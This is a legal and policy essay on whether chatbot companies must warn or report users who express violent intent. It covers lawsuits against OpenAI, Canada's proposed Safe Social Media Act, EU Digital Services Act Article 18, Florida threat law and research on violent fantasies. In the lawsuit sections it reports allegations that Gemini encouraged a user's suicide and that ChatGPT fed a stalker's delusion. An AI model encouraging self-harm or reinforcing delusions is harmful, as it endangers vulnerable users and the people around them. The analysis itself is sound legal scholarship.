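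Lior also acknowledges problems with such a duty. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers usually have less training and never meet the user. A chatbot company would also have to apply the duty to millions of people, far more than a therapist sees. Too broad a duty might encourage companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring so that they could claim not to know, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. She would apply the duty first to cases in which software has flagged the messages and people have read them, as happened before Tumbler Ridge.

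The identity of the victim may be an even greater obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which child, and he killed a boy within a day of going home. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat was to a large and unidentified group. A user who threatens his former girlfriend by name resembles Poddar, while one who writes about shooting people at a school is closer to the offender in *Thompson*. A company that did not know whom to warn could still tell the police.

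Federal law is another reason why courts that want to recognise a duty would find it easier to require a report to the police than a direct warning to the former girlfriend. The emergency exception would not let OpenAI send her the contents of the chats, so a duty to warn her directly could conflict with federal law.

### What the lawsuits argue

"Failure to warn" has two meanings in the cases against OpenAI, which are easily confused in news reports. In product liability law, it usually means that a manufacturer did not tell customers about a danger in its product. In *Tarasoff*, it means that someone who knew about a dangerous person did not warn the likely victim. A court could accept the product claim without deciding that OpenAI must ever call the police.

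The lawsuits over the Connecticut murder-suicide rely heavily on the product claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Both estates accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT badly and failing to warn of its dangers, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause one of the cases because a similar one was under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report anyone.

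A stalking case in California is closer to *Tarasoff*. A woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but did not warn the people named in his chats or suspend his access, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says the company had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the chats did name her, she avoids the problem in *Thompson*. She would still have to persuade the court that running a chatbot creates the necessary relationship, or that ChatGPT made the stalking worse.

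The Tumbler Ridge families have stronger evidence that people inside the company recognised a danger. The apparent lack of a named target makes their case harder, which is presumably why the allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a threat to "real people" matters so much to them. They also have a claim that does not depend on whether OpenAI should have called the police. OpenAI banned the shooter and then failed to notice her return, and a jury might find that letting her keep using ChatGPT was careless even if the company had no duty to warn anyone.

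Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. The father says Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to die so that he and the chatbot could be together, and that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. The case could test whether a company "knows" about a danger when only its software has flagged it. If courts decide that it does, companies will have to hire many more reviewers or use less sensitive software.

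No court is known to have ruled that a chatbot company must warn a potential victim or report a user's planned violence, but the cases may still change how companies behave. The Stored Communications Act protects companies that report in good faith but not those that stay silent, so a cautious lawyer would often recommend reporting a doubtful case.

### What Canadian law already permits

Canada's private-sector privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, already lets companies disclose a user's personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A company may give the information to a person who needs it, which could include the intended victim as well as the police. It must then tell the user in writing without delay, which could be dangerous if the user is armed.

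A separate provision allows a company to disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crim​e that someone has committed or is about to commit. This provision does not impose a similar duty to write to the user. Canadian privacy law therefore did not prevent OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge user if it believed that she was about to attack. In June 2026 the government gave notice of a bill to update the statute, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*.

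Canadian police may have less freedom than American police to read what a company sends them. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the board could lawfully search it but that the police needed a warrant. A chatbot referral differs somewhat because the company selects messages instead of handing over a whole computer. Still, a Canadian defendant could argue that the company had no power to give up his privacy for him.

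### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media platforms and chatbots. Future regulations would decide how many users a chatbot needs before the rules apply, though the government could also designate a smaller one that poses a significant risk. The clauses of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) that bear on police reports are these:

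| Section of the proposed Digital Safety Act | Effect |
|---|---|
| 12 | Companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content |
| 17 | The Commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what they should send and how |
| 51 | If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being |
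| 52 | Regulations may require further measures in the same situations |
| 58(1)(f) | Companies must give the Commission their criteria and processes, if any, for notifying police |
| 58(1)(g) | Companies must give the Commission the number of notifications, the agencies they notified and the circumstances |
| 58(5) | The published version must leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation |

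As introduced, the bill would not require chatbot companies to call the police. Under section 51, a user who expresses an intention to kill would be directed to a crisis service, and section 17 would lead only to guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP. But section 52 seems broad enough for a later regulation to make some police reports compulsory without another vote in Parliament.

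Section 17 sets a low standard. It covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a "risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In Canadian law, reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, not a probability, and section 17 does not require the danger to be imminent. OpenAI looks for a risk that is both credible and imminent. If the Commission advised companies to report all content that meets section 17's standard, referrals could rise sharply. The Commission could choose narrower circumstances, and section 18 requires it to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

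Companies might have a strong reason to follow the guidelines even without a penalty for breaking them. A family suing after an attack could point out that the company had ignored the regulator's advice, and a judge might treat that as evidence of negligence.

The transparency clauses come fairly close to the AI Transparency Act that Michael Geist proposed. The public would see regular counts of referrals and the names of the agencies involved. The Commission would also learn the circumstances of the referrals, which no outside body now does. The Commission would not automatically learn about users whom reviewers decided not to report, and section 58 does not require companies to find out how many of the users they did report were harmless.

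A company could also try to withhold the useful part of its criteria. Section 58(6) lets it leave trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information out of the published plan. OpenAI might claim that this covers its whole risk-rating system, though the Commission would still see it.

Under section 66, employees who disagree with their company's decision could write to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity confidential. If the section had existed in June 2025, one of the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police might have used it, though the Commission is a regulator and might not have acted in time.

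Users would gain less, because the chatbot provisions don't give them a right to learn that they have been referred to police. The provisions do not, however, contain a ban like the one in section 36, which forbids social media companies from telling users about a police report when notifying them of action on flagged content. McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues write in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* that a company that disobeyed an order of the Commission could be fined up to $20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

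The police clauses have attracted little attention. Most of the debate has concerned a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts and the definition of hateful content. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, describes the emergency measures for chatbots but does not mention the guidelines on notifying the RCMP. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

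By 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee would probably turn to amendments in the new year, and the government has a majority. The guidelines could come long after the bill passes. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that a Conservative MP, citing government estimates, told the House that the new regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance.

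### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires some online companies to report threats to life. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person". The duty covers crimes that have happened, are in progress or are likely to happen. The company must also provide all relevant information it has. If it can't tell which member state is concerned, it can report to the country where it is established or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

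This duty has a lower threshold than OpenAI's for referrals, because it applies when a company suspects that a crime is likely, even if it isn't imminent. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they are hosting services, which the Act defines as services that store information provided by a user at the user's request. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition because it lets users return to their saved messages. The messages don't have to be public, since the Act also treats private cloud storage as hosting. But people use chatbots mainly to get answers, and OpenAI could argue that it stores messages only as part of producing those answers. The chatbot's replies fit the definition less well than users' messages do, because the company's system generates them.

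The reading that includes saved chats seems better, at least for what the user types, but the EU's Court of Justice has not settled it. The case is easier when a user publishes a conversation through a shared link, because the company then stores it for the user much as a web host would. Classifying ChatGPT's search function as a search engine would not settle whether private conversations are included.

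OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, so the American statute may not be the main law governing a report about a user in Finland or France. If Article 18 applies, the Irish company would have to report a suspected threat that its American parent is allowed but not required to report, even if the users typed identical messages and the same reviewers read them.

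The duty still begins only when the company becomes aware of something suspicious, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. The Act does not make clear whether an automated flag counts as awareness. Article 18 would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Finnish teenager's queries unless it had noticed them before he stabbed three girls at his school.

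## Whether a threat typed to a chatbot is a crime

A company may lawfully report a message even if typing it was not a crime. The Lee County case raises the question of whether typing a threat to a chatbot is a crime more clearly than any other referral, because the woman seems to have made her threats only to Claude.

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman told a chatbot that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right then. About twenty hours later she wrote that it was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day, according to Dellinger's account of the arrest report. Anthropic's reviewers referred her to the police, and deputies arrested her at her home in Bonita Springs. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary".

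She was charged with a felony on 30 September under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written and electronic threats, according to court records. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Constantin reported that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. No court is known to have ruled on the charge since.

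Police need only probable cause to make an arrest, so they can arrest someone long before anyone decides whether the words were criminal. On 30 October, officers in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old girl who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on her school laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president' on school*). The first phrase is a question rather than a statement of intent, and the second retracts it.

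### Words that another person may view

Florida's section 836.10 makes it a crime to "send, post, or transmit" a threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The person must do so "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", a phrase that appears in both the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) and the State of Florida's *The 2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). The main dispute over the wording is whether a private chat meets this condition.

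Florida's law used to be much narrower. In 2014 a 16-year-old tweeted that he couldn't wait to shoot up his school. Florida's Second District Court of Appeal held in *J.A.W. v. State* (2016) that this was not a crime, because he had not sent the tweets to the people he threatened or their families. The law had gone more than a century without an update to address this problem, according to Courthouse News' *Florida Legislators Urged to Revisit Threat Law*.

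Florida legislators added threats of mass shootings and terrorism to the state's law on threats in 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. The law covered such threats if they were made where another person could view them. In 2021 legislators extended the same test to threats to kill or injure an individual. A threat to kill one person previously had to be sent to that person or a relative, but now it is enough that somebody else may view it. That looks like an important change for chatbot users, although a state appeals court later called the 2021 changes mostly a matter of format.

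A prosecutor would therefore start with the plain words of the statute. The woman sent a message to Anthropic's computers, where employees could read it and one did. The statute doesn't require the reader to be the target, or anyone to read the message at all.

Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, in an opinion by May (2023), upheld a finding of guilt against a juvenile who had not written to his targets publicly. He had sent a friend a Snapchat image of himself in a skull mask, holding what appeared to be a gun, with a warning not to go to school the next day. However, he had chosen to show the image to a person rather than a chatbot.

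The defence would argue that a user who writes to Claude has not chosen a person to read the message. If a message is covered because an employee could open it, so is an unsent email draft or a note backed up from a phone. Legislators worried about school threats on social media probably did not mean to cover these. Under Florida law, courts must also read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

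The closest Florida ruling on a diary can help either side. In *Timothy Ryan O'Leary v. State of Florida* (Van Nortwick, 2013), a man who had posted threats against a relative and her partner on his own Facebook page argued that he had not "sent" them to anybody. The First District Court of Appeal held that he had sent them to all his Facebook friends, one of whom was a member of the woman's family. The judge wrote that he could have kept his thoughts in a private journal or in "any other medium that is not accessible by other people" (quoted in Art Leonard Observations, *Threat Against Gay Relative and Her Partner Posted on Facebook Page*).

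Other people can access a chat with Claude in a way that they can't access a notebook in a drawer, which weakens the comparison invited by the woman's "diary" remark. The judge was also applying the pre-2018 text, and he mentioned diaries only to explain why Facebook was different. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement told officers that, under the ruling, a post is sent to anyone "allowed or authorized to view" it. Anthropic's reviewers are authorised to read flagged chats, though by Anthropic rather than by the user, whereas a Facebook user chooses his friends.

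The prosecution probably has the stronger argument on the wording alone. But accepting it would have such broad consequences that a judge may look for a limit, and the most obvious one would depend on what the user knew.

### The constitutional limit

American free speech law does not protect true threats, which are serious expressions of intent to commit unlawful violence. The Supreme Court developed this limit over more than fifty years, mostly in cases where the speaker had an audience.

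In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old at a political rally said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The crowd laughed. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because it judged from the setting and the "if" that he was making a crude political point.

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish cross burning meant to intimidate, but may not presume that intention from the burning cross alone. It described true threats as statements in which the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intention to commit violence against a particular person or group. The Court said the First Amendment does not protect such threats because banning them spares people the fear of violence and the disruption that fear causes, and helps prevent the violence itself.

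Some of these reasons apply to a chatbot conversation better than others. The Lee County messages could not frighten anyone at the sheriff's office until Anthropic passed them on. But if the woman meant what she wrote, deputies were in as much danger as if she had posted it on Facebook.

In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Pennsylvania man who had posted violent rap-style lyrics about his estranged wife and others on Facebook. The jury that convicted him under the federal threats statute had only to decide how a reasonable person would understand the posts, but the Court held that his own state of mind mattered too. It did not decide whether recklessness would be enough to convict. An appeals court later upheld the conviction anyway, finding that any jury would have concluded he knew how people would understand the posts.

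*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them frightening, to a singer he had never met. The Court held that the Constitution requires prosecutors to show the speaker had "some subjective understanding" of how threatening the words were, as the law firm Lozano Smith summarises it. Recklessness is enough, meaning the speaker was aware that others could see the message as a threat of violence and sent it anyway.

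At least one Florida appeals court requires more than this. In January 2021 a boy told a classmate on Instagram that he "might just start killing people", beginning with his friends and then the school. He then wrote that it was a prank, and later that he really had killed somebody. The classmate testified that she was frightened and couldn't tell whether he was joking. The trial judge found that he had violated section 836.10 and treated his intention as irrelevant.

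In *T.R.W., A Child v. State of Florida* (2023), Judge Warner sent the case back for a new hearing. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant sent the message to make a threat, or knew that someone would view it as one. Warner rejected the approach of an older ruling, which had ignored a defendant's claim that his letters, supposedly coated with a deadly toxin, were a hoax. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement notes that the boy who sent the Snapchat image was tried before both *T.R.W.* and *Counterman*, when a judge could still rely on how a reasonable person would react.

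The Fourth District decided *T.R.W.*, but Lee County is in the Sixth. Florida trial judges normally follow another district's ruling when their own has not ruled on the question, so the woman's lawyer can rely on *T.R.W.* for now. The Sixth District could decide that recklessness is enough, but after *Counterman* it could not return to ignoring the defendant's state of mind.

The offence does not require a real plan. In November 2018 a 13-year-old girl, angry about an arrest, sent a police officer an Instagram message saying she would blow up the police department. The state charged her over the threat without investigating it. Hendon (2020) upheld the case in *N.D. v. The State of Florida* but agreed that the statute must contain some mental element. The girl's lawyer had argued that the law failed to distinguish venting from threatening someone. The Lee County defence may argue something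 similar, although this girl sent her message directly to an officer.

### A speaker who expects no human reader

A person who believes nobody will read her words can't know that someone will view them as a threat. Under *T.R.W.*, a user who honestly thought that only software would process her message should therefore be acquitted, unless she was trying to threaten somebody through it. The same follows from *Counterman*, since she would not be aware of any risk that another person would read the message and take it seriously.

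Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers from the "diary" remark that the woman apparently didn't know employees could read her chats. That may be right, but one word reported by a sheriff is weak evidence. Someone can treat a chatbot as a diary and still have a vague idea that the company monitors it. A jury that believed she had such an idea could find her reckless, but would have more difficulty finding that she *knew* a person would see a threat.

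Prosecutors could look for evidence of what she expected. Anthropic's privacy policy mentioned disclosure to the police, but clicking "accept" hardly shows that a user read it. A reply in which Claude warned her that threats might have consequences would be much stronger evidence, as would an earlier ban for violent messages. The wording of the second message may matter too. She wrote of a "last chance" and ended by swearing at "you", which sounds like an ultimatum to somebody. If "you" meant the sheriff's office, she may have expected the message to get there, but if it meant Claude, she was perhaps venting her frustration at a machine.

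Defendants' claims that they did not expect anyone to read their messages will become less believable as more people hear about referrals. The sheriff's announcement that users are "never truly anonymous" made it a little harder for the next defendant in Lee County to make that claim. Publicity about arrests could therefore make a private outburst reckless when the same outburst would previously have been lawful, without any change in the law.

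Courts ruled on private violent writing before chatbots. In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a boy drew an attack on his school at home and left the sketch in a cupboard for two years, until his younger brother took the pad to school by accident. A federal appeals court held that the drawing was not a true threat because the boy had never intentionally shared it outside his home. In *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002), a boy wrote a letter at home about raping and murdering a former girlfriend, but he let a friend read it and discussed it with the girl. Another federal appeals court upheld his expulsion, holding that a speaker must knowingly communicate a threat to someone, but not necessarily to its target.

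Both cases concerned school discipline, and neither settles whether a chatbot is "someone". Unlike the boy in *Porter*, the user sends her words out of the house. But she communicates with a person only if she knows that a person may be reading, so the answer again depends on what she expects.

In the California case *People v. Felix* (2001), a man told a jail psychologist that he wished to kill his former girlfriend, and the psychologist warned her. The court reversed his conviction for making that threat because there wasn't enough evidence that he meant the psychologist to pass it on. California's statute is narrower than Florida's, since it requires that the speaker intend the statement to be taken as a threat and that the victim suffer sustained fear. But the case shows that a warning can be justified even when the speech that prompted it was not a crime, and the same may be true of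 referring a chatbot user to police.

California's requirement that a person intend a threat may also help explain why nobody had charged the man in the San Francisco case when his story became public in September. But he could make the diary argument less easily than the Lee County woman, because he typed a threat against Anthropic's chief executive into Anthropic's own service and so came much closer than she did to sending a threat to its target.

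Florida's courts may not decide these questions soon, because defendants often plead guilty or no contest, as the girl who threatened the police department did. Florida appeals courts also treat intention as a question for trial, so even a defendant with a good argument about what she expected may not get the charge dismissed early. Such a defendant could ask a judge to rule on "viewed by another person" before trial, as the man in the Facebook case did with "sent". But a defendant who could be sentenced to fifteen years would find it hard to refuse an offer of probation.

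### The challenge to the Florida statute

One defendant has tried to have section 836.10 struck down. She had sent a victim several threatening texts in a day, and pleaded no contest to misdemeanour assault while keeping her right to challenge the original felony charge. The Fourth District rejected her challenge in January 2025, and the Florida Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November. The public defender then took the case to the US Supreme Court.

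The brief reprinted in the *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) from the Office of the Public Defender, Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida argues that the statute would cover trash talk between *Call of Duty* players, a candidate's promise to "kill" an opponent at the polls, and an email quoting a murderous Beatles song. It also says that forwarding a bomb threat to the police would break the law. This last example isn't very convincing, because the statute applies when "the person makes a threat", and someone who forwards a threat doesn't make one. For the same reason, the statute shouldn't cover a woman who pastes a former partner's threats into ChatGPT to ask for advice.

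The brief is right that the statute does not mention intention. Its best point is that ordinary people read the statute and not the court opinions that add an intent requirement. A chatbot user who looked up the law would find a fifteen-year felony and nothing to indicate that her state of mind mattered.

### Violent fantasies shared online

Two federal cases about men who wrote to strangers online are probably the closest precedents for prosecuting a chatbot user. In both, the government had records of long, revolting conversations but could not show that anyone had been threatened or had agreed to commit a crime.

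In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a University of Michigan student had posted a story about torturing and killing a woman he named after a classmate. He also exchanged emails with a man in Ontario about abducting and hurting young women. He spent 29 days in jail. The final indictment dropped the story and relied only on the emails, under the federal law against sending threats across state or national borders.

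The trial judge dismissed the charges, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. It held that a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would take it both as a serious expression of an intention to cause bodily harm and as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. The two men seemed to be building a friendship around shared fantasies, and the emails were not an attempt to frighten anyone. A dissenting judge objected that the statute did not require intimidation.

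Under *Alkhabaz*, it is hard to see why a fantasy typed to software would be a threat, since even emails between two people who might have helped each other were not. But *Alkhabaz* doesn't bind courts in Florida, and the Supreme Court's later decisions describe intimidation as one kind of true threat without saying that every true threat must involve it. The Lee County messages also read differently from a fantasy, because the writer announced what they were about to do and didn't present it as a story.

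*United States v. Valle* (2015) concerned a New York police officer who discussed kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew with people he had met on a fetish website. His wife found the conversations and told the FBI. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Second Circuit upheld that decision. By then he had spent more than a year and a half in custody.

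Prosecutors accepted that most of his chats were fantasy but said that those with three people were real. The court could not find a reliable difference between the two groups. In the chats prosecutors called real, he had also invented a van and a house in the mountains, and the dates agreed for kidnappings passed without anyone acting on them or even mentioning them. He had looked up how to make chloroform and searched a police database for one of the women, but the court thought this fitted an elaborate fantasy about as well as a plan. The dissenting judge would have let the jury decide which it was.

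*Valle* is about proving a conspiracy, so it is more useful as a guide to evidence than as a test of when a statement is a threat. Chat logs full of names, methods and dates persuaded a jury, but the courts required real-world evidence as well. Chatbot conversations may need such evidence even more, because a chatbot often plays along with whatever scene the user sets, and its enthusiastic replies do not show that a second person took the plan seriously. How well reviewers can tell fantasy from a real plan using the messages alone is a question for research on violent fantasy.

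### Charges that need more than words to a chatbot

If a private chat is not a criminal threat, prosecutors can consider other charges, and for most of them the chat would serve only as evidence.

Stalking requires repeated conduct directed at a particular person. Florida's main definitions of harassment and cyberstalking also require that the conduct cause that person substantial emotional distress, and a woman who doesn't know about the chats can't be distressed by them. In the Palm Beach County case, the charges also rested on messages the man had sent the victim, so they didn't depend on treating his ChatGPT conversation as stalking.

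In a federal cyberstalking case described in Court Watch's *OK Google How Illegal Is This*, authorities say a man gave Google's Gemini a draft of his explicit texts and tried to find out whether prosecutors could charge him for them. Gemini first answered that the texts would probably count as cyberstalking. He then allegedly sent them to one of his victims. The draft alone would have harmed nobody, but the exchange with Gemini is almost ideal evidence of recklessness under *Counterman*, because he had apparently asked whether the words were criminal and been told they probably were.

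Attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and an act that goes beyond preparation, which federal courts usually call a "substantial step". Telling ChatGPT about a plan to wait for a woman outside her gym with a gun is not a substantial step, but driving there with the gun and waiting probably is. Between the two, a person may buy a weapon, study the building and learn the victim's routine without committing an attempt. Some preparation is a crime in itself, such as building a bomb, but buying a rifle is legal for most American adults.

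Much of the appeal of threat charges is that they let the police step in before a prosecutor could prove an attempt. This is also a reason to be careful with them, because a threat charge can punish someone for an attack that the state has no real evidence he was going to carry out.

Solicitation means asking another person to commit a crime. Someone who asks a chatbot where to find a hired killer hasn't yet asked anyone to kill. He may commit solicitation if he has an AI agent email a request for the killing, since the email could reach a person and he would be responsible for sending it. The email would then be the solicitation, and the chat would be evidence that he was behind it.

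Conspiracy is even harder to establish, because it requires an agreement between at least two people who both mean it. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a person could not form a conspiracy with a government informer alone, since the informer never intended to commit the crime. A chatbot is not even a person in law, so a reply such as "I'm in" is not an agreement that a court could recognise. Two human users who plan an attack together and consult ChatGPT about it can still conspire with each other.

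### Orders without a conviction

Police who receive an alarming referral can act without charging the user. More than twenty American states have "red flag" laws, which allow a judge to take away a person's guns temporarily without finding that he committed a crime. Under Florida's law, passed in 2018, the police must show by clear and convincing evidence that the person poses a significant danger of injuring himself or others by having a gun. The order can last up to a year. A judge can also issue a short temporary order before the person has had a chance to respond.

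Such an order avoids most of the problems with section 836.10. The judge is deciding how dangerous the person is and may consider a recent threat of violence, so it matters much less whether the user meant anyone to read what she typed. A claim to have just bought a gun, like the one in the Lee County messages, would be directly relevant. The order is also narrower than a felony charge, since it takes away the weapon and leaves the person free.

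A temporary order to disarm a user also has limits. A judge who sees only a few lines of chat may be as poorly placed to assess the user as the company was, and the user may have a complete explanation. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders when a court has found that they pose a credible threat. That decision helps defend temporary disarmament, but the man in that case had received notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

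A former partner can seek a restraining order, but only if she knows about the danger. If police tell her about the chats, she can cite them in her request, along with anything she has experienced herself. Florida also lets officers take someone for an involuntary psychiatric examination of up to 72 hours if the person appears mentally ill and likely to cause serious harm. This may suit some users better than jail.

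Stopping a person from using a chatbot raises a separate problem. *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut Off ChatGPT Access* discusses a request for an emergency order against a user who had been arrested on four felony counts and faced a further warrant for harassment and stalking. OpenAI can choose to close the account, but the commentary argues that a federal court order requiring it to do so may interfere with the user's freedom of speech, because people use ChatGPT to write. The point is fair, though a narrow order against using ChatGPT to write to or about the victim would be easier to defend than a complete ban.

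### Canada's offence of uttering threats

Section 264.1 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to knowingly utter, convey or cause any person to receive a threat to kill or injure someone. The maximum sentence is five years. As in Florida, the speaker doesn't have to intend to carry out the threat, and the target doesn't have to hear it.

The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *R. v. McRae* (2013) that prosecutors do not have to prove that the speaker meant a threat to be passed on. A prisoner had spoken to fellow inmates about hurting people connected with the case against him, and the trial judge acquitted him partly because he had said it within a closed circle. The Supreme Court set the acquittal aside.

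The inmates were people, and he knew they could hear him, so that may not apply to someone who confides in a chatbot. The Crown must also prove that the speaker meant the words to intimidate or to be taken seriously, whereas the US Constitution requires only recklessness. A Canadian who treated ChatGPT as a diary might therefore have a better defence than an American in a state that punishes reckless threats, even though American law is known for protecting speech.

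The Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages of June 2025 probably would not have supported this charge. If she described scenarios of gun violence without saying that she would carry them out, she hadn't made a threat in the ordinary sense. The families say investigators saw a threat to real people. If that is right, prosecutors would have had a stronger case, but they would still have had to prove that she meant a reader to take the threat seriously.

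The RCMP would have had other powers. Canadian police can ask a judge to ban a person from having guns for up to five years on safety grounds. A judge can also impose a peace bond, an order with conditions such as staying away from weapons, if there are reasonable grounds to fear that someone will commit serious violence. Under British Columbia's mental health law, officers can take a person to a doctor if she appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger others, and they can rely on both what they see and information they have received. The shooter's chats could have supported all of these measures, even if no prosecutor could have convicted her for typing them.

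## Telling intent from fantasy, anger and fiction

A criminal court has to decide what a speaker meant her words to convey, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic has to guess whether a user will hurt someone, usually from the conversation alone. This is hard largely because many harmless people think about killing, and some write about it.

### How common thoughts of killing are

In a survey published in 1993 by the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets, 68% of American undergraduates said they had fantasised at least once about killing someone. *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect* (Gellerman and Suddath, 2005), a review for mental health professionals, reports that about 30% of the men and 15% of the women did so often. Most of the men said their fantasies lasted at least a few minutes, and 18% had some that lasted a few hours. The longer fantasies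 tended to include a strategy, which makes it harder for reviewers who look for signs of planning to tell fantasy from intent.

Figures from later surveys varied widely. Crabb asked other students similar questions for *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, and 47% described a recent fantasy of killing someone. A frustrating or threatening encounter had set off most of these fantasies. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss reported much higher lifetime figures, 91% of men and 84% of women, according to Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed as 'bullshit'*. Buss studied 5,000 people, including 375 murderers. According to University of Texas' *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005), 54% of men who had thought of murdering a partner traced the thought to her ending the relationship. The fantasy of the man in the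 Palm Beach County case, and his reason for it, were therefore fairly ordinary, but his harassment of the woman was much less so.

A Zurich study that followed children from 56 primary schools is more useful than psychology surveys of student volunteers, who may not resemble everyone else. At 17, 13% of the participants had thought in the past month about killing someone they knew, and 36% about violent revenge on a person who had harmed them (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021, *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence*). At 20, 14% of the men and 5.5% of the women had thought in the past month about killing someone they knew, according to the University of Cambridge. Young people who had suffered more kinds of bullying, assault or abuse had more of these thoughts, so a teenager who tells ChatGPT that he wants to kill a classmate may well be a victim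 himself.

American adults report fewer such thoughts when the question is about guns. Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen surveyed more than 7,000 adults in 2025, and just over 7% said they had at some time thought about shooting another person. That is equivalent to 19.4 million people, 8.7 million of whom had the thought in the past year, according to the University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people, but study suggests options*. Gun owners were no more likely than others to have had the thought. But 8% of those who had thought of shooting someone had taken a gun to a specific place where they might do it, so not all these thoughts are idle.

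*Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* describes a survey of 5,726 Chinese adolescents, in which 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% a plan, 1.3% some preparation and 0.6% an attempt. That is one attempt for about every sixteen students who had the thought, but nearly one for every two who had prepared. The answers are self-reported, and some students may have defined an attempt loosely, but preparation still seems to be a much better warning than the thought.

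Gellerman and Suddath found no consistent evidence that violent fantasies predict violence. The best study they describe followed people who had been in hospital with a mental disorder. Of those who had recently imagined hurting someone, 26% went on to commit a violent act, compared with 16% of the rest. The difference is real but would not help much in deciding whom to report. Homicidal thoughts are a stronger reason for concern among convicted offenders. The criminologist Matt DeLisi found that offenders who had them were more likely to have committed various serious crimes, according to Iowa State University's *Offenders deadly thoughts may hold answer reducing crime*. A probation officer can use that finding because she knows the person's record, but a chatbot company generally doesn't know its users' records.

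### What attackers reveal beforehand

Studies of attackers have found that many told someone beforehand. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in public places in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They found that 79 (46.5%) had revealed an intention to do harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools for children up to 18. An earlier study of 115 public mass shooters found that 58% had done so, and the US Secret Service found that in 81% of 37 school shootings, at least one other person had known about the attack in advance.

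These studies included only attackers, so their figures can't show how likely a person who talks about carrying out a shooting is to do it. To find that out, researchers would have to start with everyone who makes such remarks and count how many go on to attack.

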